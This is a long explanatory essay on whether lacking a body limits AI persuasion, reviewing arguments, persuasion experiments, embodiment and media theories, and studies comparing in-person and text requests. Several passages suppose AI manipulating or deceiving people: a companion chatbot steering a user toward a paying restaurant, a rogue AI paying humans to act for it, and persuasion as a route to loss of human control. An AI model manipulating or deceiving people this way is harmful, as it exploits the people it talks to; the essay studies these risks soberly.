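# Whether lacking bodily presence limits the persuasive power of AI

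## The claim that persuasion needs a body, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does through communication. People persuade each other in conversation, in print and on screens, and computer programs now persuade people too. Most of these programs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to text. A language model has no face or body, and it has a voice only if a company adds one.

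The question of whether lacking a body limits AI's influence comes up mostly in arguments about how dangerous AI could become. Many of the feared scenarios require people to cooperate by voting a certain way, sending money, handing over a password or carrying out a physical task. Some sceptics doubt that written messages could get people to do such things, because they think persuasion depends heavily on social cues, the signals beyond the words themselves, such as tone of voice, gaze, gesture and touch.

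### The argument in four steps

Written out, the doubt looks like this:

1. Persuasion rests on embodied social cues.
2. AI systems lack those cues.
3. So the persuasive power of AI systems is limited.
4. So people overstate the dangers that depend on AI influencing people.

Few writers hold all four. In *Artificial Influence*, a paper on how AI might change persuasion, Burtell and Woodside (2023) accept the starting point that a disembodied system is at a disadvantage because body language and speech shape trust. Yet instead of drawing the reassuring conclusion, they warn that highly persuasive AI, once it is everywhere, could contribute to people losing control of their own future.

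In Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, the text of a 2016 talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski asked how Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled, would get an unwilling cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour cleverly and still fail. Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would start out in the same position, because it would have to talk people into things. As an argument about bodies, this is weaker than it looks, because people, unlike cats, understand English, and Hawking could have asked a neighbour to pick up the cat. Cegłowski also imagines a burly Einstein losing the same struggle, and infers that even an AI with a body might fail to get its way, in which case the lack of a body would not explain the failure.

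A forum post, *levels of superpersuasion*, develops this doubt through the example of a mother who can get her child to send flowers on Mother's Day when the chatbot Claude cannot. The child can close the laptop on Claude, but the mother will be sad the next time they meet. Similarly, a car salesman can offer a ride in a nice car, and an employer can offer money and status. The post compares an AI confined to one text channel to a superb chess program playing with only half its pieces. But most of the advantages it lists do not require a body. Money and status can be offered without meeting in person, and the mother could get her flowers by text message. The post also allows for an AI that is as persuasive as history's most charismatic leaders and works on many people at once, so even the limit it suggests is not very reassuring.

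Some related claims are about whether an AI without a body can have understanding or intelligence. The computer scientist Mark Lee (2020) argues that AI will need a robot body before it can truly understand emotions, and *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records the view that nothing can be intelligent without a body, a childhood and a culture. These claims could be true without limiting AI's influence, because persuasion is a change in the listener, and a system that feels nothing might still move people.

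Books show that persuasion can happen without bodily cues, so the opening premise is false if "rests on" means that persuasion requires them. Burtell and Woodside mention *Silent Spring*, which contributed to the eventual ban on the pesticide DDT even though most of its readers never met its author. The milder premise, that bodily cues make persuasion stronger, deserves testing, and the questions are how much the cues add and whether an AI system has something else that makes up for lacking them.

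A stock reply to the objection that AI has no body is that a system able to talk people into acting doesn't need hands. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) addresses the objection under the heading "AI Has No Body". It treats a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organisations and human operators, and concludes that consequential influence is possible without a body. This answers the objection that AI cannot lift or build things, but it doesn't rebut the four-step argument against AI's persuasive power, because it assumes AI has that power.

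A defender of the reply can argue that an AI could pay people instead of persuading them. When the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that a rogue AI would begin without manpower or physical resources, a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, answered that anyone can earn money at a remote job and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. A website called Rentahuman.ai offers AI systems a way to hire people, although The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* suggests that the site is a joke. Payment has its own limits, and Lee replied that local authorities would want to meet the chief executive before they allowed a large factory. Still, the last step of the argument does not follow from the one before, because an AI that persuades poorly could be dangerous if it had money.

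### Three outcomes, and where manipulation fits

"Influence" covers at least three different results, and bodily cues might matter to one and not to another.

The cheapest is a changed opinion. Someone rates a policy at 40 out of 100 before a conversation and at 54 after it. The new answer costs nothing to give. Burtell and Woodside borrow a distinction from the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, for whom an opinion is a person's usual response to a specific question and an attitude is an inclination to approach or avoid something. They think the most dangerous effects come from changed attitudes, which lie closer to what people do. (Many experimenters use "attitude" for the survey rating itself, so the word needs watching.)

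A costly action is one that takes money, time, privacy or safety from the person who performs it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured this separately from opinion, in an experiment where people could give away part of a real £1 bonus. Earlier work had found that the effects of AI persuasion on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated, so a large shift in ratings is poor evidence of what the same people would do.

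Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone or something and is distressed by its loss. People can form this bond with companion chatbots, which they use for friendship, romance or emotional support over weeks or months. Someone can become attached without changing any opinions, but the bond can later be used to persuade them. Burtell and Woodside imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to have for dinner, and the partner names a restaurant that has paid to be mentioned.

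Writers disagree about whether manipulation counts as persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which offers people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which skips that process by deceiving them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, uses a much wider definition of persuasion that explicitly includes deception and relationship-building. The wider definition is more convenient for the question about bodies, because a warm voice and a steady gaze can help a con artist just as much as an honest doctor. Manipulation is then the part of persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

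### From text to the same room

*AI Apology* (2024), a review of research on machines that apologise, cites a classification of artificial agents into chatbots, voice interfaces, virtual agents with a visible body, and social robots. Adding a person in the room to the end of this list gives a rough ordering of channels by bodily presence.

| Channel | Cues it adds | Human version | AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
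| Text | Only wording, length and timing | Typed chat, letter | Chatbot |
| Voice | Tone, pace, hesitation, laughter | Telephone call | Voice assistant |
| Video or avatar | Facial expression, gaze, gesture | Video call | Computer-generated face or figure |
| Robot | A body in the same space, movement, some touch | None | Social robot |
| In person | Full human expression and touch | Face-to-face meeting | None |

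The order is only approximate. A robot with a stiff plastic face shares the listener's room but may express less than a good avatar on a screen. Besides giving cues, robots can also act in the physical world, as Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) point out of embodied AI, so a listener might warm to a robot because it is useful rather than because it has eyes.

More cues do not necessarily mean more influence. *If I Can See You* (2026) examined how close relationships with AI companions change when the companion gains a visible body in the user's surroundings. The body could support comfort and a sense of being together, and it made the companion easier to interpret. It could also feel intrusive, constrain the user's imagination and expose a private relationship to other people. Researchers use the term "social presence" for the sense of being together with another person or mind. It is separate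 from bodily presence, since someone may feel it when reading a chatbot's replies but not when sitting across a desk from an inattentive official.

The table also complicates the premise that AI systems lack social cues. A text-only model does lack them, but a system with a synthetic voice or an animated face has cues of a kind, even though it has no living human body. Experiments are needed to determine whether people respond to a synthetic voice or face as they would to a human one.

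### How an experiment measures a persuasive effect

Suppose researchers recruit two groups at random and ask everyone to rate a policy from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favour). One group then talks to a persuader who argues for the policy. The other group has a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone rates the policy again. In this invented example the persuaded group moves from an average of 40 to 54, and the comparison group from 40 to 41. The persuasive effect is

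(54 − 40) − (41 − 40) = 14 − 1 = 13 points.

Subtracting the comparison group's one point matters because ratings can change for reasons unrelated to the persuader's case, such as seeing the question a second time or feeling more agreeable after a pleasant chat. Random assignment makes it likely that the groups were alike at the start, so the remaining difference is likely due to the persuader's case. Simon compares a shift of about ten points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it.

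To compare two persuaders, the researchers add a third group for the second persuader. If that persuader moves people from 40 to 50, its effect is 10 − 1 = 9 points, and the gap between the persuaders is 13 − 9 = 4 points. The comparison group's drift doesn't affect the gap, because the same one point is subtracted from both effects. This holds only when both persuaders are tested in the same experiment, on the same topics and with the same sort of listener, so comparing a 13 from one study with a 9 from another tells us little.

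Hackenburg and colleagues followed this plan with some refinements. They averaged three 0–100 ratings per person, used a chat with ChatGPT about a non-political topic as the comparison, and adjusted for each listener's starting attitude and the issue under discussion. They reported each gap with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If the range includes zero, the experiment has not shown that one persuader is better. They compared donations the same way, using the share of the £1 bonus that people gave away, so one point meant one penny. They also contacted participants again months later to see whether the shifts had lasted.

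An effect measured this way covers only part of what persuasion requires outside a laboratory. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) borrows an older distinction from political science between a "receive" step, in which the message reaches someone, and an "accept" step, in which the person comes round to it. Most experiments measure only acceptance, because their paid participants have already agreed to sit through the conversation. Simon thinks that getting people's attention is difficult and that changing a view they already hold is harder still, and Linch gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects than to laboratory scores. Scarce attention limits human persuaders too, but a person on the doorstep may be harder to ignore than a message on a phone. If so, a body would help with the receive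 step, which most experiments don't measure.

### Which comparison would test the claim

The persuader can be a human or an AI system, and can work with or without bodily cues. That makes four cells.

| | Without bodily cues | With bodily cues |
|---|---|---|
| **Human persuader** | A person typing | A person in the room |
| **AI persuader** | A text-only model | An AI system with a voice, face or robot body |

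To test whether bodily cues strengthen human persuasion, researchers have to compare a person typing with a person in the room. For imitated cues and AI persuasion, they must compare a text-only model with the same model given a voice, a face or a robot body. Testing the claim that AI is a limited persuader because it has no body requires comparing the text-only model with the person in the room, which changes both the persuader and the bodily cues.

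The best-known contests set a text-only model against a person typing, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI beat even expert humans under those conditions. These contests show which side is more persuasive when neither has bodily cues, so they cannot show by themselves that bodies do not matter.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a text-only model has an effect of 13 points and a person typing has an effect of 9. If being in the room adds 3 points, the person reaches 12 and the model is still more persuasive. If it adds 6, the person reaches 15 and is more persuasive. The milder form of the opening premise, that bodily cues help, is true in both cases, so it doesn't establish whether AI is less persuasive than a person in the room. The person is more persuasive only if presence adds more than the model's lead in text, which here is 4 points.

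It is also unreliable to take AI's lead over humans from one study and subtract the gain from presence found in another, because moving a conversation from a keyboard to a room changes more than the available cues. People usually talk faster than they type, so a human persuader may get through more arguments in person in the same ten minutes, and a higher score would then be partly due to speed. Hackenburg and colleagues left spoken and face-to-face persuasion to future research, noting that humans might be either more or less persuasive in those settings.

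## Why a body might matter to persuasion, and why it might not

Theorists disagree about how much a persuader loses by not being physically present. Several philosophers hold that people understand and trust one another through their bodies, and two well-known theories of telecommunication rank channels by how closely they resemble a face-to-face meeting. Other researchers would expect a persuader who can only write to lose little, or even to gain. Most of these ideas predate language models, and most concern understanding, trust or office work, so applying them to AI persuasion requires a further inference that sometimes fails.

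### The philosophical case for the body

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty wrote in 1945 that "it is through my body that I understand other people" (quoted in Moran 2013, *‘There is no brute world, only an elaborated world’*). Someone who sees a red face and a stamping foot sees the anger itself, he thought, and doesn't have to infer a hidden mind by comparing the movements with their own or recalling what being angry is like. In his view, understanding a gesture consists in the readiness of the onlooker's own body to make it or respond to it. If this is right, a listener who receives only text has lost the most direct access people have to a speaker's feelings.

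This account is harder to apply to persuasion, because Merleau-Ponty was asking how one person can know another as a person at all. His readers disagree even on that question. Overgaard (2017), in *Other Minds Embodied*, rejects the common reading that embodiment dissolves the problem of other minds, and finds three problems in Merleau-Ponty's book where others had seen one. Merleau-Ponty also treated speech as a kind of gesture, with a style and an emotional tone that a listener takes up much as they would a movement. He even thought that we sense other people in the things they have made for their own use, such as a pipe or a spoon. So on his account, a letter could convey a good deal of its writer.

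In *Participatory Sense-Making*, De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007) focus on the exchange between two people rather than on the single body. They argue that two people who coordinate their movements and utterances can arrive at meanings that neither would have reached alone. One of their examples is two strangers who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. Neither wants the encounter to continue, but each sidestep makes another matching one more likely, so the interaction has a pattern that neither chose.

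De Jaegher and Di Paolo's best evidence comes from an experiment by Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen (1985), in which mothers and babies saw each other on a pair of television monitors. When the experimenters replaced the live picture of the mother with a recording from earlier in the session, the babies became seriously upset. The recorded mother was just as expressive, but her expressions no longer responded to anything the baby did. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. De Jaegher and Di Paolo take the babies' distress to show that responsiveness matters in addition to expression. The experiment also suggests that being in the same room matters less than one might think, because the babies could interact happily with their mothers over live video.

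A chatbot can answer what someone has just typed, which no book or broadcast can do, but it can't nod, look doubtful or break in while they are still working out a sentence. De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe a video call with a time lag, in which one speaker praises a presentation, mistakes the delayed reply for disagreement and tones down the praise. The other speaker then goes along with the weaker version, so the delay changes the opinions both of them express. A voice system with natural timing could avoid such faults, so a machine might achieve the coordination in time that this part of the theory describes without having a body.

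De Jaegher and Di Paolo also require both parties to a social interaction to be autonomous agents, and they base their demanding definition of autonomy on living organisms. If one party is not autonomous, the other is merely dealing with a tool. A language model may well fail this test, though it could still persuade a listener who takes it for an agent.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2009), in *On the Internet*, makes the argument that bears most directly on persuasion, because it is about trust. He sets aside the trust we place in a mail carrier, which requires no handshake, and considers the trust that someone will look after our interests even at a cost to their own. He reasons as follows:

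1. To trust someone in this way, you have to make yourself vulnerable to them, and they have to be vulnerable to you.
2. Part of such trust comes from experiencing that the other person does not take advantage of your vulnerability.
3. So you have to be in the same room as someone who could hurt you or humiliate you in public, and see that they don't.

Dreyfus ties trust to the body, using the example of a merger. He writes that investment bankers know two chief executives won't trust each other enough after many teleconferences. They need to spend several days together, and will probably settle the deal over dinner. Ess, in *Trust and Information and Communication Technologies*, traces a related view to the Danish philosopher K. E. Løgstrup, who grounded trust in the fact that embodied creatures are vulnerable and depend on each other to survive.

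Dreyfus's third step does not follow from the second. Anyone who sends a secret or an intimate photograph by phone is vulnerable to the recipient, and learns something about the recipient if they keep it private. Public humiliation doesn't require being in the same room either. Dreyfus hedges much of the passage with "perhaps" and "it seems", and he allows that distance gives "some sense of trust", though a much weaker one. This leaves the weaker claim that serious trust is harder to build at a distance.

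The requirement that both sides be vulnerable is a bigger obstacle for AI, because a listener can confide in a chatbot but can do little to hurt it. This matters more when the goal is to get the listener to hand over savings or break a rule at work than when it is to change their opinion. We often believe what people tell us about tax policy even if we would never lend them money.

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that machine-learning systems cannot master open-ended conversation, although they may cope in narrow settings such as booking a table. In their view, a conversation arises from complex systems, namely two people with their own histories and intentions, in a setting that changes as they talk. A machine-learning system is a mathematical model fitted to a sample, and they argue that past conversations are not a representative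 sample of future ones because each remark can alter the context in which the next has to make sense. Landgrebe and Smith add that machines lack the intentions that steer a human speaker.

Later evidence weakens the strong reading of Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) asked people to chat by text with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes and then pick out the person. People picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had instructed it to play a character. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is short and that a test of conversational mastery would take days. But persuasion doesn't require that kind of mastery, because a persuader who became incoherent after an hour could still have changed someone's mind in the first ten minutes.

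### Two rankings of channels

Social scientists studying telephones and office memos reached a similar view. John Short, Ederyn Williams and Bruce Christie proposed social presence theory in *The Social Psychology of Telecommunications* (1976). They used "social presence" to mean roughly how vividly the other person stands out to someone using a channel, and they treated it as a quality of the channel rather than a feeling in the listener. They measured it by asking people to rate channels on scales such as cold to warm and impersonal to personal. Face-to-face meetings scored high, business letters low, and video and audio in between.

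Short, Williams and Christie expected the channel to matter most when people have to manage a relationship, as in bargaining or getting to know a stranger, and to matter little when they are exchanging facts. An experiment in which a chatbot argues about a policy with a stranger, using mostly facts, is closer to the second kind of task, so text could do well there without seriously contradicting social presence theory.

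Richard Daft and Robert Lengel set out media richness theory in the 1980s, originally as an account of how managers should communicate. They distinguished uncertainty, where people lack information, from equivocality, where people have information but can read it in conflicting ways. They thought a written report could resolve uncertainty, but equivocality called for a "rich" channel. They judged richness by how quickly feedback comes, how many kinds of cue the channel carries, whether it allows natural language, and how far the message is tailored to its recipient.

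A chatbot does well on Daft and Lengel's list. It replies at once, in ordinary language, to one particular person, and lacks only the variety of cues. They ranked written documents low because a memo in 1986 was slow and often addressed to nobody in particular. Those weaknesses had little to do with the lack of a body, and most of them don't apply to a chatbot.

There is also evidence that people sometimes do better with a channel that conveys less. Kenton O'Hara and colleagues (2009) collected diaries from people whose mobile phones could make video calls, when this was still unusual, and found that the average user made one such call every two weeks. Video could show more than callers wanted. One participant, in bed with his girlfriend, called his parents by audio because he knew they disapproved of the relationship. A persuader can have similar reasons to stay out of sight, because a face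 can show boredom or greed as well as warmth.

### Four things a body might add

At least four different mechanisms could help one person persuade another face to face, though these writers tend to credit presence as a whole. A synthetic voice or an avatar could reproduce some of these mechanisms but not others.

Bodily cues can carry emotion from a speaker to a listener. When a charity collector's voice catches as she describes a flood, for example, the listener can feel some of her distress. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* (Fuchs and De Jaegher, 2009) lists bodily resonance, the attunement of feelings, and coordinated gestures, faces and voices among the components of such an exchange. For the cue to work, the listener has to perceive it and react to it, but the collector doesn't have to feel the distress. A good actor can produce the same effect. A synthetic voice can therefore supply tone,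 pace and laughter, and an avatar can add gaze and expression, as long as the quality and timing are good enough. They can't supply touch, and they are unlikely to reproduce the mood of a crowded hall.

**Cues that prove sincerity.** The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that people can use involuntary expressions such as blushing to tell who is trustworthy, because liars find these expressions hard to fake. A cue is evidence of sincerity only if sincere speakers produce it more often than insincere ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a slight tremor appears in the voices of 60% of sincere speakers and 20% of liars. A listener who began with even odds should then move to

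0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75,

or 75% confidence that a speaker with the tremor is sincere. Now suppose that the speaker is a program that can add the tremor to any sentence. The cue appears just as often in lies as in truths, and the listener should stay at 50%.

A synthetic voice cannot prove sincerity, but it can imitate a tremor, and the imitation will work for as long as listeners respond to tremors out of habit. Real bodies may not provide much proof of sincerity either. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of experiments in which people judged whether someone was lying, and found that they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of those experiments used strangers and low stakes, and people may do better with friends. But if listeners can barely read a signal, an AI system loses little by lacking it.

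People sometimes give money to a stranger at their door because refusing face to face is awkward, even if nothing the stranger said convinced them. This pressure depends on the listener believing that someone can see them and will think less of them for refusing. A human caller on video can exert it. An avatar can also look straight at the listener, but a listener who thinks nobody is there has less reason to be embarrassed and can close the window without offending anyone.

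An avatar's drawn eyes might still trigger the same reaction by reflex. Melissa Bateson and colleagues (2006) alternated pictures of eyes and flowers above an honesty box in a university coffee room, and found that people paid nearly three times as much in the weeks with eyes. But Stefanie Northover and colleagues (2017) combined many experiments with images of eyes and found no overall increase in generosity, which weakens the case for avatars. People can also feel this pressure without seeing a face if they believe a chatbot will report their answers to an employer or a doctor.

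Customers can rely on a shopkeeper's word partly because a shopkeeper who cheats them may lose their business, the shop's reputation or a court case. Having a body makes the shopkeeper easier to hold accountable, because people can find, avoid, sue or arrest the shopkeeper. Giving a chatbot a voice or a face doesn't make it more accountable, since it has no more to lose than before.

Someone can be accountable for what an AI says even though the AI has no body. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Listeners who know that a company can be held liable for what its chatbot says have a reason to believe the chatbot. The listener's own accountability matters too, since people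 may feel less bound by promises they make to a machine.

A trial that gives a chatbot a realistic voice mainly tests the effect of emotional cues, and perhaps of imitated sincerity. If the voice adds nothing to persuasion, that doesn't show that a person in the room would add nothing, because the voice doesn't supply the social pressure or accountability that comes with a person's presence.

### Why text might lose little, or gain

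Burtell and Woodside summarise four factors that Carl Hovland and colleagues thought important to persuasion: the communicator, the content of the message, the predispositions of the audience, and how long the response lasts. A body is part of the first factor. Lacking one may not weaken a persuader much if persuasion depends mostly on content, or if readers can imagine a good communicator for themselves.

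The communication researcher Joseph Walther developed the second possibility in his hyperpersonal model (1996). He noticed that people who met through text sometimes liked each other more than people who met in person. He argued that readers who know little about a partner fill the gaps with flattering guesses, while writers choose what to reveal and have time to edit it. Each person then responds to the other's improved version, which encourages both to keep presenting themselves that way.

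Walther, Celeste Slovacek and Lisa Tidwell (2001) tested part of this with photographs. They compared new online groups with groups that had worked together online for a long time, and showed some of them pictures of their partners. The pictures made new partners like each other more but long-standing partners like each other less, presumably because the real face fell short of the imagined one. So the model predicts a benefit from not being seen only after people have had time to form an impression, and a single ten-minute conversation may be too short for that.

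A language model has most of the advantages that Walther attributed to writers. It can compose a polished reply to every message, and it never looks tired. It is less certain that readers idealise it, because Walther's readers knew they were imagining a real person. Someone who knows that the writer is a program might imagine a patient, impartial expert, or a corporation that wants their data.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people treat computers socially even when they know computers aren't people. In their best-known experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more favorably than those who used a different computer or paper, as if to avoid hurting its feelings. The computer had no face, and participants denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

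The psychologist B. J. Fogg applied this idea to persuasion. He argued that computers can act as persuasive social actors if they show cues such as personality, emotion, language or a social role, and can then use praise, similarity and the urge to return a favour (described in Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026, *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans*). Most of these can be put into words, so a text-only model can use them. However, Evelien Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and did not find the effect. She suggests that people respond socially to technology that is new to them. If so, the social response to chatbots could fade as people get used to them, although chatbots give far more social cues than a 1990s desktop computer did.

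Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model is the most influential account of how content persuades. People who are motivated and able to think carefully about a message, or "elaborate" on it, take the central route and weigh its arguments. Those who lack either the motivation or the ability take the peripheral route and rely on surface cues, such as how attractive the speaker is. Vonschallen and colleagues note that attitudes formed on the peripheral route tend to be more temporary.

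Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman (1981) demonstrated the two routes. They played students a recording in favour of making all final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some heard that the exam could begin the next year, and others that it was ten years away. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and told students that they came from either an expert commission or a high-school class. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who would have graduated by then responded mainly to the supposed source.

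If a speaker's body works as a peripheral cue, it should help less the more a listener cares about the topic, so a text-only AI would lose little with an interested reader. Text can also supply peripheral cues, including the number of arguments. A reader who isn't thinking carefully may be impressed by the number alone, which is one reason to take claim density seriously as a rival explanation of AI's success in text.

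A person standing in front of you could lead you to think harder about what they say. The body would then be more than a surface cue, because it would strengthen good arguments and expose weak ones. Some psychologists doubt that there are two routes to persuasion. Vonschallen and colleagues describe the rival "unimodel", in which arguments and cues are both evidence that a listener weighs in the same way. On that view, an honest face and a good statistic can substitute for each other, so a persuader without a face could compensate with more statistics.

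### A limit that has nothing to do with bodies

Some sceptics expect AI persuasion to be limited for reasons other than the lack of a body. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe AI as a powerful but ordinary technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, rather than a separate and potentially superintelligent species. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

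Narayanan and Kapoor think computers can far outperform people at chess because human limits, such as slow calculation, are severe there. In some other tasks, they think, the outcome is partly unpredictable no matter how clever the forecaster is, which limits how well anyone can do, and skilled humans are already close to that limit. If persuading people against their interests is such a task, a cleverer persuader could do little better than a skilled human. Giving the AI a body would not raise the limit, and taking away a human persuader's body would matter only if it made them perform well below it.

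They object that many persuasion experiments cannot test this prediction, because agreeing with a claim at the end of a chat requires no sacrifice and people are often glad to give a bonus to charity. The objection also applies to the £1 bonus in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, so AI's lead over expert humans in that study doesn't refute the prediction. But the lead makes the prediction harder to defend. It suggests that trained humans were not near the limit of how much opinions can be changed, so a defender would need to explain why they are near the limit for actions that require sacrifice.

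The prediction is also imprecise. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it is unclear how to treat minor human weaknesses such as limited patience, yet these could matter, since a human fraudster may lose patience after fifty messages. "Against their own self-interest" is ambiguous because a victim of investment fraud acts against their interest while believing that they are serving it. People may be very hard to talk into knowingly harming themselves but much easier to deceive about what will harm them. One fair test would be to pay people for correct answers to a quiz and have a human or an AI argue for a wrong one, so that anyone who was persuaded would lose money. That would test deception, and an AI that did better than humans could still be poor at persuading people to accept a loss knowingly.

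### What would count against each theory

The table gives each theory's prediction for a persuader who lacks bodily cues. Several are inferences from theories about other subjects, and the theorists might have stated them differently.

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Merleau-Ponty on gesture | Listeners grasp the persuader's feelings less directly | Readers recognise a speaker's feelings as quickly and accurately as people who can see the speaker |
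| Participatory sense-making | Persuasion suffers when the two sides can't adjust to each other in real time | Delays, or replies that ignore the listener's reactions, make no difference |
| Dreyfus on trust | Listeners take fewer serious risks on the persuader's word | People risk as much for someone they have only written to as for someone they have met |
| Landgrebe and Smith on conversation | An AI fails in open-ended conversation, with or without a body | An AI holds long, unrestricted conversations and persuades as well as people do |
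| Social presence theory | Text loses most where the relationship matters | A channel that feels warmer persuades no better, even in bargaining or personal requests |
| Media richness theory | Text loses most where the facts allow conflicting readings | Adding voice and face doesn't help on ambiguous questions |
| Hyperpersonal model | Text loses little, and may gain as acquaintance grows | Seeing the persuader still increases liking and persuasion after weeks of writing |
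| Reeves and Nass on computers | Text alone is enough to draw a social response | Praise or favours from a text-only system have no effect on people who know it is a machine |
| Elaboration likelihood model | Text loses little with interested listeners and more with uninterested ones | Interested listeners move much further when the same arguments come from someone in the room |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction | AI gains no meaningful lead over trained humans in persuading people against their interests, whatever the channel | An AI gets clearly more people than trained humans do to act against their interests |

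Many of these theories can be true together because they concern different listeners and different outcomes. If text changed opinions on tax policy as much as a face-to-face meeting did, as the elaboration likelihood model predicts, Dreyfus and the social presence theorists could accept the result with little change to their views. Their views would be harder to defend if text did as well when a persuader asked people to give a large sum of money or take a serious personal risk. A large advantage for speaking in person would be hardest to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model if the audience cared about the topic and received the same arguments either way.

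## Human persuaders in person, on video, by voice and in writing

Researchers can test what bodily cues add by keeping the persuader human and the message the same, and changing only the channel. Few studies do this cleanly. Overall, the studies suggest that being there in person helps a lot when someone asks a stranger for a favour, but only a little when someone tries to change a stranger's opinion. This seems plausible, because refusing someone to their face is awkward, while people can keep an opinion to themselves. But some of the difference comes from the studies' designs.

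### Asking a stranger for a favour

A widely quoted figure is that asking in person works 34 times better than asking by email. It comes from *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016), in which 45 university students each asked ten strangers to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire for no pay. Twenty-six students approached people on campus and 19 sent emails, using scripts that were as similar as possible. On average, 7.15 out of ten people agreed in person and 0.21 by email, or about 186 of 260 people against 4 of 190. Four more people agreeing by email would have halved the ratio.

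Much of the gap may have arisen before anyone considered the request. It is hard to ignore a student who is standing in front of you with a questionnaire, but an unknown number of the people who didn't answer the emails never read them. In the terms that Chen and colleagues borrowed from political science, the emails may have failed mostly at the "receive" step. (The university's ethics board had its own view of the emails. It worried that students were spamming each other, and stopped this part of the experiment early.)

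Roghanizad and Bohns's second experiment measured the decision to agree more directly, because it tested people who had already responded to a first message. Sixty new requesters asked strangers who had agreed to fill in a questionnaire for $1 to proofread a document as well, unpaid. In person, an average of 5.43 out of seven people agreed (78%), compared with 2.43 out of seven by email (35%), so asking in person was about twice as effective.

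The email figure is shaky because only 44 of the 210 people who received an email completed the paid questionnaire. Roghanizad and Bohns drew repeatedly from those 44 to simulate a group of 210, which adds no evidence, though they report that the raw data lead to the same conclusions. The emails were also less personal than in the first experiment, because the ethics board wanted a technician to send them all in one batch from an invented university address.

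The strangers also rated how they felt about the request. Those asked in person trusted the requester more than those asked by email (an average rating of 5.66 against 4.37) and felt more empathy (4.63 against 3.96). They also reported more discomfort at the thought of refusing, but that gap was smaller (3.35 against 2.98). So the awkwardness of saying no may matter less than the impression that the requester is genuine. However, the strangers gave these ratings after deciding whether to help, and those who agreed may have then convinced themselves that the requester was trustworthy.

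The requesters foresaw that refusing would be more uncomfortable in person, but not that strangers would trust them less by email or comply less often. In the first experiment, they expected about half of the strangers to comply, whichever channel they used. Roghanizad and Bohns later compared requests made in person, by video, by phone and by email. According to Toronto Metropolitan University, where Roghanizad works, people again expected small differences between channels and found large ones when they made real requests. Asking in person worked best, and video and phone worked better than email. In *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom*, Catt (2021) advises people who have to ask from a distance to use video or phone. Roghanizad and Bohns also ran the earlier research, so their follow-up is not an independent replication.

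Independent evidence comes from efforts to get people to vote. Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2000) ran a field experiment with about 30,000 registered voters in New Haven, Connecticut, and found that in-person visits raised turnout substantially, letters raised it slightly and telephone calls did not raise it. Voting takes more effort than filling in a questionnaire, and people do it after the canvasser has left, so embarrassment in front of the canvasser can't fully explain the effect of visits. But David Nickerson (2006) found in eight later experiments that calls from volunteers did increase turnout. The calls in New Haven may therefore have failed partly because they were poorly done, and not only because the caller wasn't physically present.

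An AI system that emails strangers would have the same disadvantage as the 19 students. A chatbot already has the attention of someone who opens it to ask for a recipe, so the twofold figure is a better guide to its disadvantage than the 34-fold figure.

### Reading, hearing and watching an argument

Unread messages are less of a problem in opinion experiments, which usually hold attention roughly constant. Many researchers report results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary, so that they can compare surveys with different scales. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.08 standard deviations is 2 points.

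Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They recruited 7,609 Americans and used 72 short clips, 48 of them political advertisements and 24 popular YouTube videos about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned participants to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or see nothing. Participants then said how far they agreed with the message's main claim. Those who had watched or read it also said whether they believed the events in it had really happened.

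Video made people more confident that the events were real, by 0.26 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.28 for the COVID-19 clips. Its advantage in changing attitudes was only 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations, respectively. The largest advantage in persuasion for any clip was smaller than the smallest advantage in belief. So a viewer can be surer that Bernie Sanders called for free public universities without being much more inclined to agree with him.

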